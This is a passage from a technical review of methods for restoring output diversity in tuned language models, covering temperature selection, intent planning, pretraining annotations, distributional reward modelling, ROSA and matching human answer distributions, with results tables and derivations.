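The clearest failure on single-answer prompts comes from *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026). Kong and Lin used GPT-4o to sort about 37,000 prompts into nine kinds of conversation and chose a temperature for each kind by hand, from 0.3 for "rigorous" to 1.5 for "playful". They trained a small network to place new prompts among the nine kinds, and a formula turned each position into a temperature. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the method's win rate was 30.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best fixed temperature.

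On GSM8K, however, accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 77.2% when the model always took the most probable token. The method gave every maths problem a temperature between 0.82 and 0.88 and placed only 5% of them closest to "rigorous". The formula averages over pairs of opposites, such as formal and playful, so a prompt with no clear match gets a middling temperature. Kong and Lin explain that a bare maths problem gives few clues about the social setting, and suggest that a separate selector could send such prompts elsewhere. A short factual question gives equally few clues, so the selector would have to recognise those prompts too, which is the hardest part of choosing a temperature.

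### Ideas that temperature can't bring back

Even a perfect choice of temperature can't restore an idea that tuning has almost eliminated. Suppose a story's plot depends on one token. The tuned model gives the familiar plot a probability of about 99.9% and a good alternative one in a million. The remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens that would make no sense there, so each has a probability of one in 100 million. Raising the temperature has this effect:

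| Temperature | Familiar plot | Good alternative | Nonsense tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 97.9% | 1 in 102,000 | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 1 in 15,000 | 32% |
| 1.8 | 22% | 1 in 9,900 | 78% |
| 2 | 9% | 1 in 11,000 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1 in 22,000 | 99.5% |

The alternative's probability never rises much above one in 10,000, and by then most draws are nonsense. The alternative is 100 times as probable as any single nonsense token, but there are 100,000 nonsense tokens, and a higher temperature raises the probabilities of the least probable tokens by the largest factor. The risk of nonsense also accumulates, because the same temperature applies to every later token. If each token had a 2.1% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token story would have a 99% chance of containing some.

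A cut-off such as top-k could remove the nonsense if it kept exactly the two good tokens, but the number of acceptable tokens varies by position. Top-p at its usual settings would remove the less likely good token along with the nonsense.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse the same problem mathematically in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. Grammar and meaning rule out most tokens at most positions, but a language model gives every token some probability. They prove, for a simplified model, that as the temperature rises, coverage of good text often increases at first but eventually falls. They conclude that a model has to learn broad coverage during training before temperature can be a useful control.

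Tests on real models fit this account. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 990 model-generated ideas covered 22 categories at a temperature of 1 and 23 at 1.5, while 990 human ideas covered 28. At a temperature of 2, the text was often too garbled to categorise. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) found that the novelty of answers from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 4 Scout stayed fairly flat as the temperature rose, while several smaller or less heavily aligned models gained more. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), where models responded to one another over many turns, the meaning of their responses generally shifted most at intermediate temperatures.

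### Drawing the plan first

A story's plot depends on far fewer choices than its wording does. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to vary the plot separately from the wording. The model first writes a short "intent", such as a few keywords or a one-line summary, at a high temperature. It then follows that intent to write the answer at a lower temperature. For the story about a doctor, it might draw "retired surgeon, granddaughter, torn kite" one time and "night shift, estranged twin" the next. Changing one keyword can change the whole plot, and a short plan has few words that could turn out to be nonsense. Developers can teach a model this format with examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning it on answers that another model has labelled with intents.

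The reasoning behind the two temperatures comes from an identity for entropy, where $i$ is the intent and $r$ the answer:

$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r \mid i) - H(i \mid r)$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely plans, so $H(i)$ is 3 bits. If every answer follows its plan closely enough for a reader to recover the plan, the last term is zero and the choice of plan adds all 3 bits of variety to the answers. If the answers ignore their plans, the last term is also 3 bits and cancels the first, so planning adds no variety. A very high temperature in the second stage makes answers more likely to ignore their plans, which is why Ahmed and colleagues keep it lower there.

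They tested the method on 182 recent programming problems with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | Solved in 1 try | Solved in 5 tries | Solved in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| Min-p sampling | 34 | 47 | 51 |
| Intents | 30 | 50 | 55 |

Varied plans helped when the model had several tries and a program could pick out the working solution. The loss on the first try is small enough to be chance, but SPL also did worse on the first try in maths. On MATH, intents raised first-try accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5%. The random plans probably didn't cause this gain, because using one temperature for both stages worked just as well there. Writing an intent before each step seems to have made the model reason in smaller, clearer steps.

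Ahmed and colleagues also combined intents with DPO, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. At every level of semantic entropy, the version with intents earned more reward than ordinary DPO, and its answers were less often incoherent. But it scored worse on five measures related to toxicity. The researchers suggest running a safety filter on each intent, which would take little compute because intents are short, but they haven't tested this.

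The plans still come from a tuned model, so if tuning has reduced a plan's probability to one in a million, raising the temperature at the planning stage has the same problem as before.

### Learning the plans before post-training

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tries to avoid that problem by teaching the model to plan during pretraining. Another language model writes short tags for each pretraining passage, and these are placed just before the passage. For one passage from an old novel, the tags list the characters' names and give the topic as family relationships, the domain as literature and the action as departure. The model being trained therefore learns to predict plausible tags from the text so far, and then to write a passage that fits them. The tags vary widely because the pretraining text covers books, forums and much of the web.

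Supervised fine-tuning then uses examples made of a prompt $x$, tags $z$ and a response $y$, but the loss counts only the tokens of the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

The model practises writing good responses to given tags, and gets no direct training on which tags to choose. The aim is a model whose answers follow

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

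where $R$ is the choice of tags learned in pretraining and $Q$ is the way of responding learned in fine-tuning. The two share the same weights, so fine-tuning can still shift the choice of tags indirectly. When someone uses the model, it writes tags and then a response, and the researchers keep only the response.

The researchers pretrained models of three sizes from scratch and asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled eight features of each story, including its main character, location and genre, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels:

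| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of six times less collapse applies to the largest model, whose variety fell by 0.26 instead of 1.68. The method needed both the annotated pretraining and the tags during generation. Variety stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when the researchers skipped the pretraining, and it fell to 7.01 in the largest model when they left out the tags.

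Across a range of temperatures, the annotated models wrote much more varied stories than ordinary models at the same quality, as scored by a judge model. They also kept their accuracy. The largest scored 36.4% on GSM8K, against 35.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, and averaged 62.3%, against 62.4%, across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. The printed stories are less reassuring. One, tagged "world-building" and "global issues", moves from "Once upon a time" to a soaring crime rate and a decline in the medical field. Some awkwardness is normal for a model this small, but the story also suggests that tags from across the web don't always suit a fairy tale.

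In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Varying the training data directly is the kind of test that Karouzos and colleagues call for in their Olmo 3 study. With ordinary fine-tuning, fewer topics in the data led to fewer topics in the model's stories, but this effect was much weaker with annotations. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning copies the narrowness of its examples, at least for stories.

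None of these models went through preference tuning. The same method should be possible with DPO, by leaving the tags out of the loss, but a reward model that scores certain plots higher could still make the responses match their tags less closely.

### Random noise in place of a written plan

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to get a similar effect without a written plan. (Their method is unrelated to the PRISM collection of contested topics.) They collect many answers to each prompt from several teacher models and keep a few that differ as much as possible. They then fine-tune a model on these answers while adding noise, in the form of small random numbers, to the embeddings of the prompt's special tokens. They add the same kind of noise when the model is used, and hope that each draw will lead it to a different good answer.

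These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on story prompts. Variety is 100 minus the average similarity between stories as a percentage, and model judges scored quality out of 100:

| Training | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Varied answers, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Noise, randomly chosen answers | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Full method, noise off during use | 37.7 | 45.4 |
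| Full method | 41.4 | 51.0 |

The full method did well on both variety and quality, but the noise doesn't seem to work mainly by choosing between plots. The varied answers alone account for nearly all the gain in variety. Adding noise to them raised variety by only 1.3 points and quality by 9.2, whereas if the noise mainly chose between plots, one would expect variety to gain more than quality.

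The training objective doesn't reward using the noise to choose an answer either. Suppose a prompt has two good answers and each draw of noise is equally likely to be paired with either. A model that ignores the noise and gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the noise to choose, giving one answer 90% and the other 10%, has an average loss of 1.20. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the objective by ignoring the noise, and attribute their results to how training proceeds over a limited number of steps. Their results are better evidence for training on varied answers, which the experiment on story topics also supports, than for using noise in place of a plan.

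### Prompts that allow only one plan

Of these methods, the network from Dhuliawala and colleagues comes closest to detecting when a prompt has one right answer, because it learned from maths problems with known answers. But a temperature of 0 makes a model repeat its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and paraphrases of the same prompt can still get different answers.

Intent Factored Generation has no such mechanism. Ahmed and colleagues tuned the two temperatures separately for their maths and programming tests, but used the same pair for every prompt within a test. Using the same pair for every prompt would be dangerous for a model that also has to refuse requests. If a tuned model plans to refuse 99% of the time and to comply 1% of the time, drawing the plan at a temperature of 2 raises the chance of complying to about 9%. Xu and colleagues also had to choose the amount of noise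 by hand, using twice as much for maths and programming as for stories.

Annotations could in principle adapt to the prompt by themselves. Pretraining text that follows a factual question usually stays on one subject, so the tags should vary less than they do for a story. But a tag may contain the answer. If someone asks who discovered penicillin, a tag listing the people mentioned would name the discoverer before the response begins, and fine-tuning would not have corrected a wrong name there. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* recommends tags only for choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the strategy of a proof but not its result. Its accuracy tests showed no sign of harm, but the researchers didn't check whether repeated answers to a factual question agreed.

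A learned network could combine the two approaches by setting the temperature of the plan, close to zero for dates and refusals and higher for stories. None of these studies tried this. The network would need a different reward from the one Dhuliawala and colleagues used, because when answers are scored one at a time, ten different good stories score no higher than one equally good story repeated ten times. MoDA's diversity reward, which includes a quality threshold, is one candidate.

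## Distributional Preference Learning and disagreement between raters

A model that varies its answers only where variety is welcome needs a signal for which prompts those are, and disagreement between raters is an obvious candidate. Nearly all raters who know when the Berlin Wall fell will prefer the answer 1989 to 1990, but raters will often disagree about which of two good stories is better. Standard reward models lose much of this information because they give each answer a single score.

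In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead. They start from hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income, a lapse of attention, or the instructions the rater was following. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

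### How standard training combines raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained under the Bradley–Terry assumption ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. An answer ties with itself, so $p(a,a)$ is one half. The result follows from the point at which training can't improve the scores any further. There, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

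$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side grows with $r(a)$, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. Real datasets fall far short of this, and many contain only two answers to each prompt.

Suppose two groups of raters read three stories:

| Story | Value to group 1 (60% of raters) | Value to group 2 (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
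|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Gentle | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.63 |
| Sad | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.30 |

The funny story beats each of the others 60 to 40 and has the highest average value. But the gentle story has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the sad one. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these comparisons gives the gentle story a score about 0.31 higher than the funny one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the stories equal probability, the ideal tuned model produces the gentle story about 95% of the time.

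Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If group 1 claimed to like the sad story better than the gentle one, the gentle story's count would fall to 0.43 and the funny story would win.

A better way of fitting the comparisons can't fully solve the problem, because comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose an answer is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The raters split 50–50, and the answer is better on average. If it were worth 1 and −3 instead, the raters would split the same way, but the answer would be worse on average.

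### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional Preference Learning (DPL) trains on the same comparisons but predicts a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. When a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, its loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. A categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents differences between judgements, so collecting more data would not necessarily shrink it. In the example, the funny story should get a standard deviation of about 4.9 and the gentle one about 0.5.

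Developers can use the spread to score answers cautiously by replacing the mean with a low quantile, such as the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. For a normal distribution, that value is $\mu - 2.33s$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their first reward models could tell from the prompt which criterion applied, because most of the harmlessness prompts tried to provoke harmful behavior. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then trained reward models from Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe answer and one harmful one:

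| Scoring method | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

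All of the improvement came from caution, since both DPL models did worse than the single score when judged by their means. The best result cut failures from 47 pairs to 25. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these scores, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

DPL also detected that the labels mixed two criteria. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers:

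$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

For the normal version, this was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both.

The discarded first attempt is also encouraging, because it shows that a single-score reward model can learn different standards for different kinds of prompts. The model learned one standard for dangerous prompts and another for ordinary ones because its training labels used different standards for the two.

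Cautious scoring is less suitable for stories. The 1% quantile is about −5.4 for the funny story and 2.3 for the gentle one, so cautious scoring would reject the funny story, which 60% of raters prefer. It penalises an answer that some people find dull in the same way as one that some people find dangerous.

The predicted spreads are also hard to compare between prompts. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the scale could differ from one prompt to the next. A larger spread for a prompt asking for a story than for one asking for a date might therefore reflect only a difference in scale.

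Fang and colleagues prove that two rough labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, fix the scale. If the two thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer is rated acceptable in 84% of judgements and good in 50%, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4.

With such labels, accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 73.2% to as much as 82.1% for models trained on one dataset. But existing reward models or DeepSeek models supplied the labels, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. Low quantiles also helped select answers that a separate reward model rated more highly, which further supports caution about quality.

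### Deriving variety from uncertainty

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement to encourage variety. Their method, ROSA, replaces the single reward function with a distribution $\rho$ over reward functions. Each function could represent one group's taste or one guess about what is correct. The model draws $n$ answers, and each reward function counts only the answer it scores highest:

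$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{1 \le i \le n} R(x,y_i)\Big]$$

With a single reward function, always giving the highest-scoring answer is optimal. If several answers tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is equally good, so varying the answers doesn't increase the reward.

Now suppose there are two reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each accepts a different answer. If the model gives the first answer with probability $p$, the objective is

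$$0.6\big[1-(1-p)^n\big] + 0.4\big[1-p^n\big]$$

With $n = 2$, always giving the first answer scores 0.6. Giving it 60% of the time scores 0.76, the maximum. In the story example, the same objective produces the funny story 72% of the time and the gentle one 28%. It never produces the sad story, because both groups prefer the gentle one.

ROSA's ideal model spreads its probability only over answers that at least one reward function favours, which is an advantage over simpler ways of rewarding variety. An entropy bonus leaves some probability on every answer, including bad ones. Multiplying reward by diversity can rank a model that is wrong half the time above one that nearly always repeats the same right answer.

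But the result depends heavily on $n$. For two reward functions that each accept a different answer, the formula in the paper gives these figures:

| Weight of the rarer preference | How often its answer appears, n = 2 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 49% |
| 10% | 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 1% | 34% |

Any of these results might be welcome when the choice is between two good stories. But if careless raters gave the wrong date for the Berlin Wall a weight of 1%, the ideal model with $n = 8$ would state that date about a third of the time. The method therefore requires removing errors from the distribution of rewards before training.

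GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues first tested ROSA on a tiny model that wrote sequences of integers. One reward function rewarded sequences with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded the opposite parity. The two rewards cancel when averaged, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to produce both kinds of sequence about equally often.

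They then trained Gemma 2 2B on maths problems with four reward functions, each rewarding only correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly medium-length answers, while ROSA covered all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. This shows that the method can control variety, but only length was varied. In a long answer printed in the paper, the model solves a simple problem, then repeats the steps several times and adds general remarks about complex numbers.

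In the last test, eight judges scored each maths answer, and either six, three or one of them had the correct solution. ROSA handled the bad judges better than ordinary training, and better than methods that used the lowest score or subtracted the standard deviation. The model trained with ROSA also solved more problems from a newer competition when allowed several attempts.

In theory, ROSA works less well for someone who asks only once. Suppose six judges are right, the other two each favour a different wrong answer, and $n$ is 8. The ideal ROSA model would then give the right answer only 44% of the time, while a model with ideal ordinary training would always give it. As with SPL, hedging makes sense only when something can check the answers afterwards.

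The researchers wrote the reward functions for these tests by hand. A DPL model couldn't directly replace those functions, because it predicts the spread of scores for each answer separately and doesn't record which answers please the same people.

### Why raters disagree

Disagreement justifies variety when tastes differ. It doesn't when a question is hard or some raters are careless. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes in two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. These were the main ones, apart from disputes over refusals:

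| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. A careless rater could also have caused disagreement over a pair in which one answer happened to be longer.

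Even real differences in taste don't always call for random variety. Someone who likes short answers is better served by a model that remembers this preference than by one that is brief half the time. When a request is unclear, the model may need to ask the user what they meant. Aesthetic taste, the cause most relevant to stories, accounts for a fairly small share of the disagreements.

Standard reward models were no better than chance at identifying the divided pairs, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49 (chance is 0.5). The original DPL loss reached 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but predicted raters' choices much less accurately than a single score did. Improved versions, which also learned either from ties and the strength of preferences or from numerical ratings, reached 0.58 to 0.65. Ordinary disagreement is evidently much harder to detect than the conflict that Siththaranjan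 and colleagues created by relabelling their data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one of the improved models to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. This is a more serious problem, because a model that varied its answers wherever raters disagreed would often do so on borderline requests, where Larsen found refusals already unstable.

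Difficult questions can produce a similar pattern. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, so label errors are more common on some questions than others. A reward model could learn this pattern and predict a wide spread of scores for a hard question with one right answer.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model whose predicted distribution can have several peaks, unlike a normal distribution. Multiple peaks appeared more often where human ratings were more polarised. Two peaks suggest that raters fall into two groups, but we can't tell from the peaks whether the groups differ in taste or one has the facts wrong.

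Some researchers try to remove errors before modelling the disagreement that remains. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards labels that contradict the recorded preference, then treats differences between the remaining quality labels as real. This removes only contradictions, so it would keep a careless choice if the labels matched it.

On questions of judgement, a model can also express disagreement between raters within a single answer. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) uses GRPO to reward a model when its stated confidence matches how much the raters agreed.

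### Asking the same person again

Repeated ratings can separate some causes of disagreement that pooled ratings can't. Suppose two people each rate a story twice. If one gives it 9 both times and the other gives it 1 both times, they probably have different tastes. If each gives it 9 once and 1 once, neither has shown a stable opinion. The pooled ratings are identical, so a model can't distinguish these cases without data on who gave which rating.

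In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such instability in PRISM, the collection of conversations on contested topics. One rater had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had formed one on the spot in another 32%. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common such ratings are overall.

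They also compared harm ratings for requests with the same meaning but different wording. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

These inconsistencies don't cancel out, because less consistent raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing those raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This matters for cautious scoring because careless ratings may make dangerous answers look more acceptable. But Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether removing these raters produces a better reward model. Traits such as age or politics also did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

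Raters can also be consistent and still disagree for reasons that don't justify more varied answers. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean comforting and another always takes it to mean informative, both will give stable ratings, and the remedy is clearer instructions. A rater who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will make the same mistake every time the question is repeated. People can also hold stable, sincere and opposing views on whether a model should answer a dangerous request, but the developer still needs one policy.

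Developers therefore need to know what raters disagree about as well as how much. They could collect separate ratings for correctness, harm and taste, and repeat some ratings to check that they are stable. They could then apply cautious scoring to harm and use an objective like ROSA's for differences in taste among correct, safe answers. None of these studies tested that combination.

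## Training models to match the spread of human answers

A reward model that predicts a spread of scores can record that people disagree, but developers still have to decide how the tuned model should answer. One option is to train it on people's own answers, so that it gives each answer about as often as people do.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect a range of views. A model with distributional pluralism, the subject of this section, gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model with steerable pluralism answers from whatever view it is asked to take.

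Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives an example from a US survey, which asked what priority the government should give to increasing spending on education. Of those who answered, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done. If someone puts this question to a model ten times, the three kinds of pluralism look like this:

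| Pluralism | Ten answers to the question | Variety within an answer | Variety between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Ten summaries of all four positions | High | Low |
| Steerable, asked for a low-spending view | Ten arguments for a lower priority | Low | Low |
| Distributional | About five for "top priority", three or four for "important", one for the rest | Low | High |

Comparing samples misses the variety within each of the Overton model's answers, as with Slocum and colleagues' question about income inequality. The Overton model's answers have a semantic entropy of zero, while the distributional model's have one of about 1.03. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary tuning is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long chat answers usually include several perspectives anyway.

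Ordinary tuning seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of people in the US, using a distance that is zero when the proportions match. The distance was 0.36 for the base version of Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the tuned version, and it was also larger for the tuned version in nearly all their other comparisons.

### Measuring whether a model is too narrow or too broad

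Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with a target instead of treating more variety as better. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of people who give answer $a$. For the education question $C(p)$ is 0.41, so two randomly chosen respondents agree 41% of the time. If $q$ is the model's distribution, the collision ratio is

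$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

A model that always answers "top priority" has a collision probability of 1 and a ratio of 2.4, which is too narrow. One that gives each of the four answers equally often has a ratio of 0.6, which is too broad. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's, but the model may still not give each answer as often as people do. If it swapped the human shares for "top priority" and "should not be done", its ratio would still be exactly 1.

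Supervised fine-tuning can correct the spread in both directions because its loss is the cross-entropy between people's answers and the model's:

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Training can't change the entropy of people's answers, $H(p)$, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero and the model's distribution of answers matches people's exactly. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, is $q(a) - p(a)$, the model's probability for that answer minus the share of people who give it. Training therefore lowers the probability of "top priority" if the model gives that answer 95% of the time and raises it if the model gives it 25% of the time.

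Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities can't differ by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$. With a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. The bound is useful for multiple-choice answers but not for long texts, where the divergence adds up over tokens. If each token of a 200-token story contributed 0.01, the bound would be about 1.4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

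With limited data, a model can miss the target on either side. Imagine training it many times on different samples of people's answers, and let $b$ be the average trained model's probabilities minus the true ones. The average ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p\cdot b\Big]$$

The variance term covers differences between training runs, and it always makes models look narrower. If people split 50/50, and half the runs learn 60/40 and half learn 40/60, the average is right but each run has a ratio of 1.04. The last term can be negative. For example, a model that stays at 50/50 when people split 80/20 has a ratio of 0.74.

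### Results on surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large surveys: the US General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. These are the median collision ratios before and after training on all the data:

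| Model | GSS, before | WVS, before | ANES, before | All three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |

Training on small datasets could worsen the match. Qwen3.5 2B began with about the right spread on the GSS, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in the series before falling again. With more than about 3,000 training answers, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the target.

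The models also learned which answers were common. The researchers measured this with total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before training and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterwards. The ratios stayed close to 1 when the models were compared only with respondents whose answers had not been in the training data.

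In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on programs that people had submitted to coding sites, then compared how much the models' and people's programs varied in structure. Before training, the two Gemma models' programs varied less than people's, and the two Qwen models' programs varied more. Training moved all four models closer to the human level. But the comparison included every program that Python could parse, whether or not it solved the problem, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

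These results are compatible with the Olmo 3 study, where supervised fine-tuning removed much of the base model's variety, including on contested topics. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the spread of answers in its training examples. Olmo 3's Think line learned from two teacher models, while these models learned from tens of thousands of people.

Preference tuning could undo the match to the spread of human answers by magnifying small differences in reward. If a reward model scored "top priority" just 0.1 higher than the other answers, the ideal tuned model at $\beta = 0.1$ would give that answer 76% of the time instead of 54%. Skobelev and colleagues make the general point that more data can remove estimation errors, but not a gap that the training objective creates.

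### Training on many distributions at once

A general assistant can't rely on survey data for every question. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) try to teach models the general skill of matching a distribution. They collected more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including people's opinions, ratings, poems and random draws. Each training example contains a task description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, for example to infer whose opinions it is predicting.

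The researchers trained three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in this way and compared them with the original base models and the developers' instruction-tuned versions. These are averages over the three families on tasks from sources not used in training:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target proportions | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
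| Different valid answers in 100, given a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The base models gave varied answers, but often invalid ones unless they saw examples. The instruction-tuned models usually gave valid answers but repeated them. Spectrum Tuning largely avoided both problems. It worked nearly as well when it started from the instruction-tuned models, so the narrowing was reversible. Given only a description, these models reached the same distance of 0.069 and gave 33.4 different answers.

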